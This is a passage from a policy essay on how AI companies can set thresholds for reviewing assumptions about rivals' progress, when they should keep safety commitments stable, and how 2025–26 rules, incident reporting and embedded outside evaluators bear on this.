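After two or three false alarms, staff may stop taking the signpost seriously. Each false alarm also takes time they could have spent on testing.

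Requiring two low readings in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 1%. But if the lead had shrunk, the chance of detecting it would fall from 50% to 25%, and with quarterly readings the company would have to wait three months for the second one. The company would do better to check a low reading immediately by another method. The check would help less if both methods relied on rivals' published results, because neither would detect a strong model that a rival was keeping private.

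Managers can also weaken a register by changing a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. After April's reading, the head of product might argue that 30% was always too cautious and propose 60%, which would leave the company with nothing to do because the estimate is 56%. If the register also lists the costs used to set the threshold, the head of product would have to justify 60% by claiming that preparing the schedule would cost twice as much as everyone thought, or that being overtaken would do half as much damage. The company could also apply new thresholds only to later readings.

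Some thresholds should change, and Anthropic may well have been right to replace its threshold for self-replicating models with a checkpoint. But outsiders can't always tell an honest correction from an excuse, so a company that wants people to believe its explanation should publish the evidence behind it.

A rival could also exploit a signpost by announcing a test result that exaggerated its progress, if it knew that a strong result would make the company shorten its own testing. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but would also stop outsiders from checking whether the company had followed its own rule.

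### The case for leaving a plan alone

Some plans are valuable because other people can rely on them. Suppose a rival will pause development only if it thinks there is at least a 70% chance that the company will keep its own pause for a year. If the company reviews its pause every quarter, and each review has a 12% chance of ending it, the chance that the pause lasts through all four reviews is

$$0.88^4 \approx 0.60,$$

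so the rival won't join. With two reviews a year, the chance rises to about 77% and the rival will. Even if each review is careful and honest, the company might achieve more by holding fewer of them.

A stable plan is also easier to practise. If several organisations have to act together and one changes its playbook, the others may be working from different instructions. Revisions are most disruptive in emergency plans, because people in an emergency have little time to check which version their partners are using.

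Preparing for a commitment's failure can make that failure more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, which may not attack someone who stands their ground but may attack someone who backs away to get a head start. An AI company that urges its rivals to agree on minimum testing times while visibly preparing to cut its own may convince them that it doesn't expect an agreement to last. When preparing carries this risk, Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners prepare in secret or wait until the first approach is clearly failing.

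They also accept that planning for a single likely future is reasonable in a stable and predictable world, and give the Cold War as an example. AI companies are in a very different position because their estimates of a rival's progress can become outdated within months. This is a strong reason to keep reviewing the estimates, but a weaker one to keep reviewing promises, which may be useful because they don't change with every new estimate.

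A company could promise to finish its most important safety tests whatever its rivals do, and use its current estimate of the lead only to schedule the rest. If it then estimated the lead at four months, it would reorder the remaining tests but still be bound by its promise. Keeping the promise might do great harm if a rival were reckless and the tests delayed a model that could have helped defend against it. Companies that make their safety commitments depend on their competitors can fairly point to this risk, but they should expect rivals to discount those commitments, since a change in the competition could end them.

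### Triggers and outside evaluators in 2025–26

Recent rules for AI developers include parts of this approach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares rules from several countries. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take when a model crosses a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements.

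Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with binding law. Under the code, they define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might develop models that surpass the highest tier. They also set "trigger points" for further tests, based on measures such as the computing power used in training or the number of people with access. An estimated date is especially useful for keeping an assumption under review, because everyone can see when the date has passed.

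A Chinese framework comes closest to attaching actions to signposts. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits on acceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line should get stronger safeguards and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line can face restrictions on its development or release. The laboratory intended the framework as an example for developers to adopt.

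As Zhang and colleagues describe these rules, the thresholds concern what a developer's own model can do. They help developers keep reviewing their assumptions about a runaway model or about how much a model could help a criminal. They help much less with assumptions about how far behind a rival is or which states might steal a model. Incident reports could supply some of the evidence needed to review those. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. But a report to a regulator won't change another company's plan unless the regulator shares what it learns.

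Companies' own policy reviews are less systematic, and only Google DeepMind's look as if they might follow a schedule. The nearest published equivalent to the invented register entry is the analysis of competitors that Anthropic must sometimes include in its risk reports. But this analysis has no threshold, because Anthropic hasn't said how large a "significant lead" is.

Outsiders may soon be able to examine AI companies more closely. Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the US government place auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also recommended regular emergency drills whose results would update the government's plans. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam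 Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

How much these arrangements help with assumptions about adversaries will depend on what the outsiders can see. Evaluators who only test models will learn what those models can do, but not what the company's planners believe about a rival. If the evaluators can also read planning documents, they could record the planners' estimates before an exercise and compare them with those made afterwards. They could also check whether the company acted as promised when a signpost crossed its threshold. An auditor could do the same once a year if the company had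 written down its assumptions.
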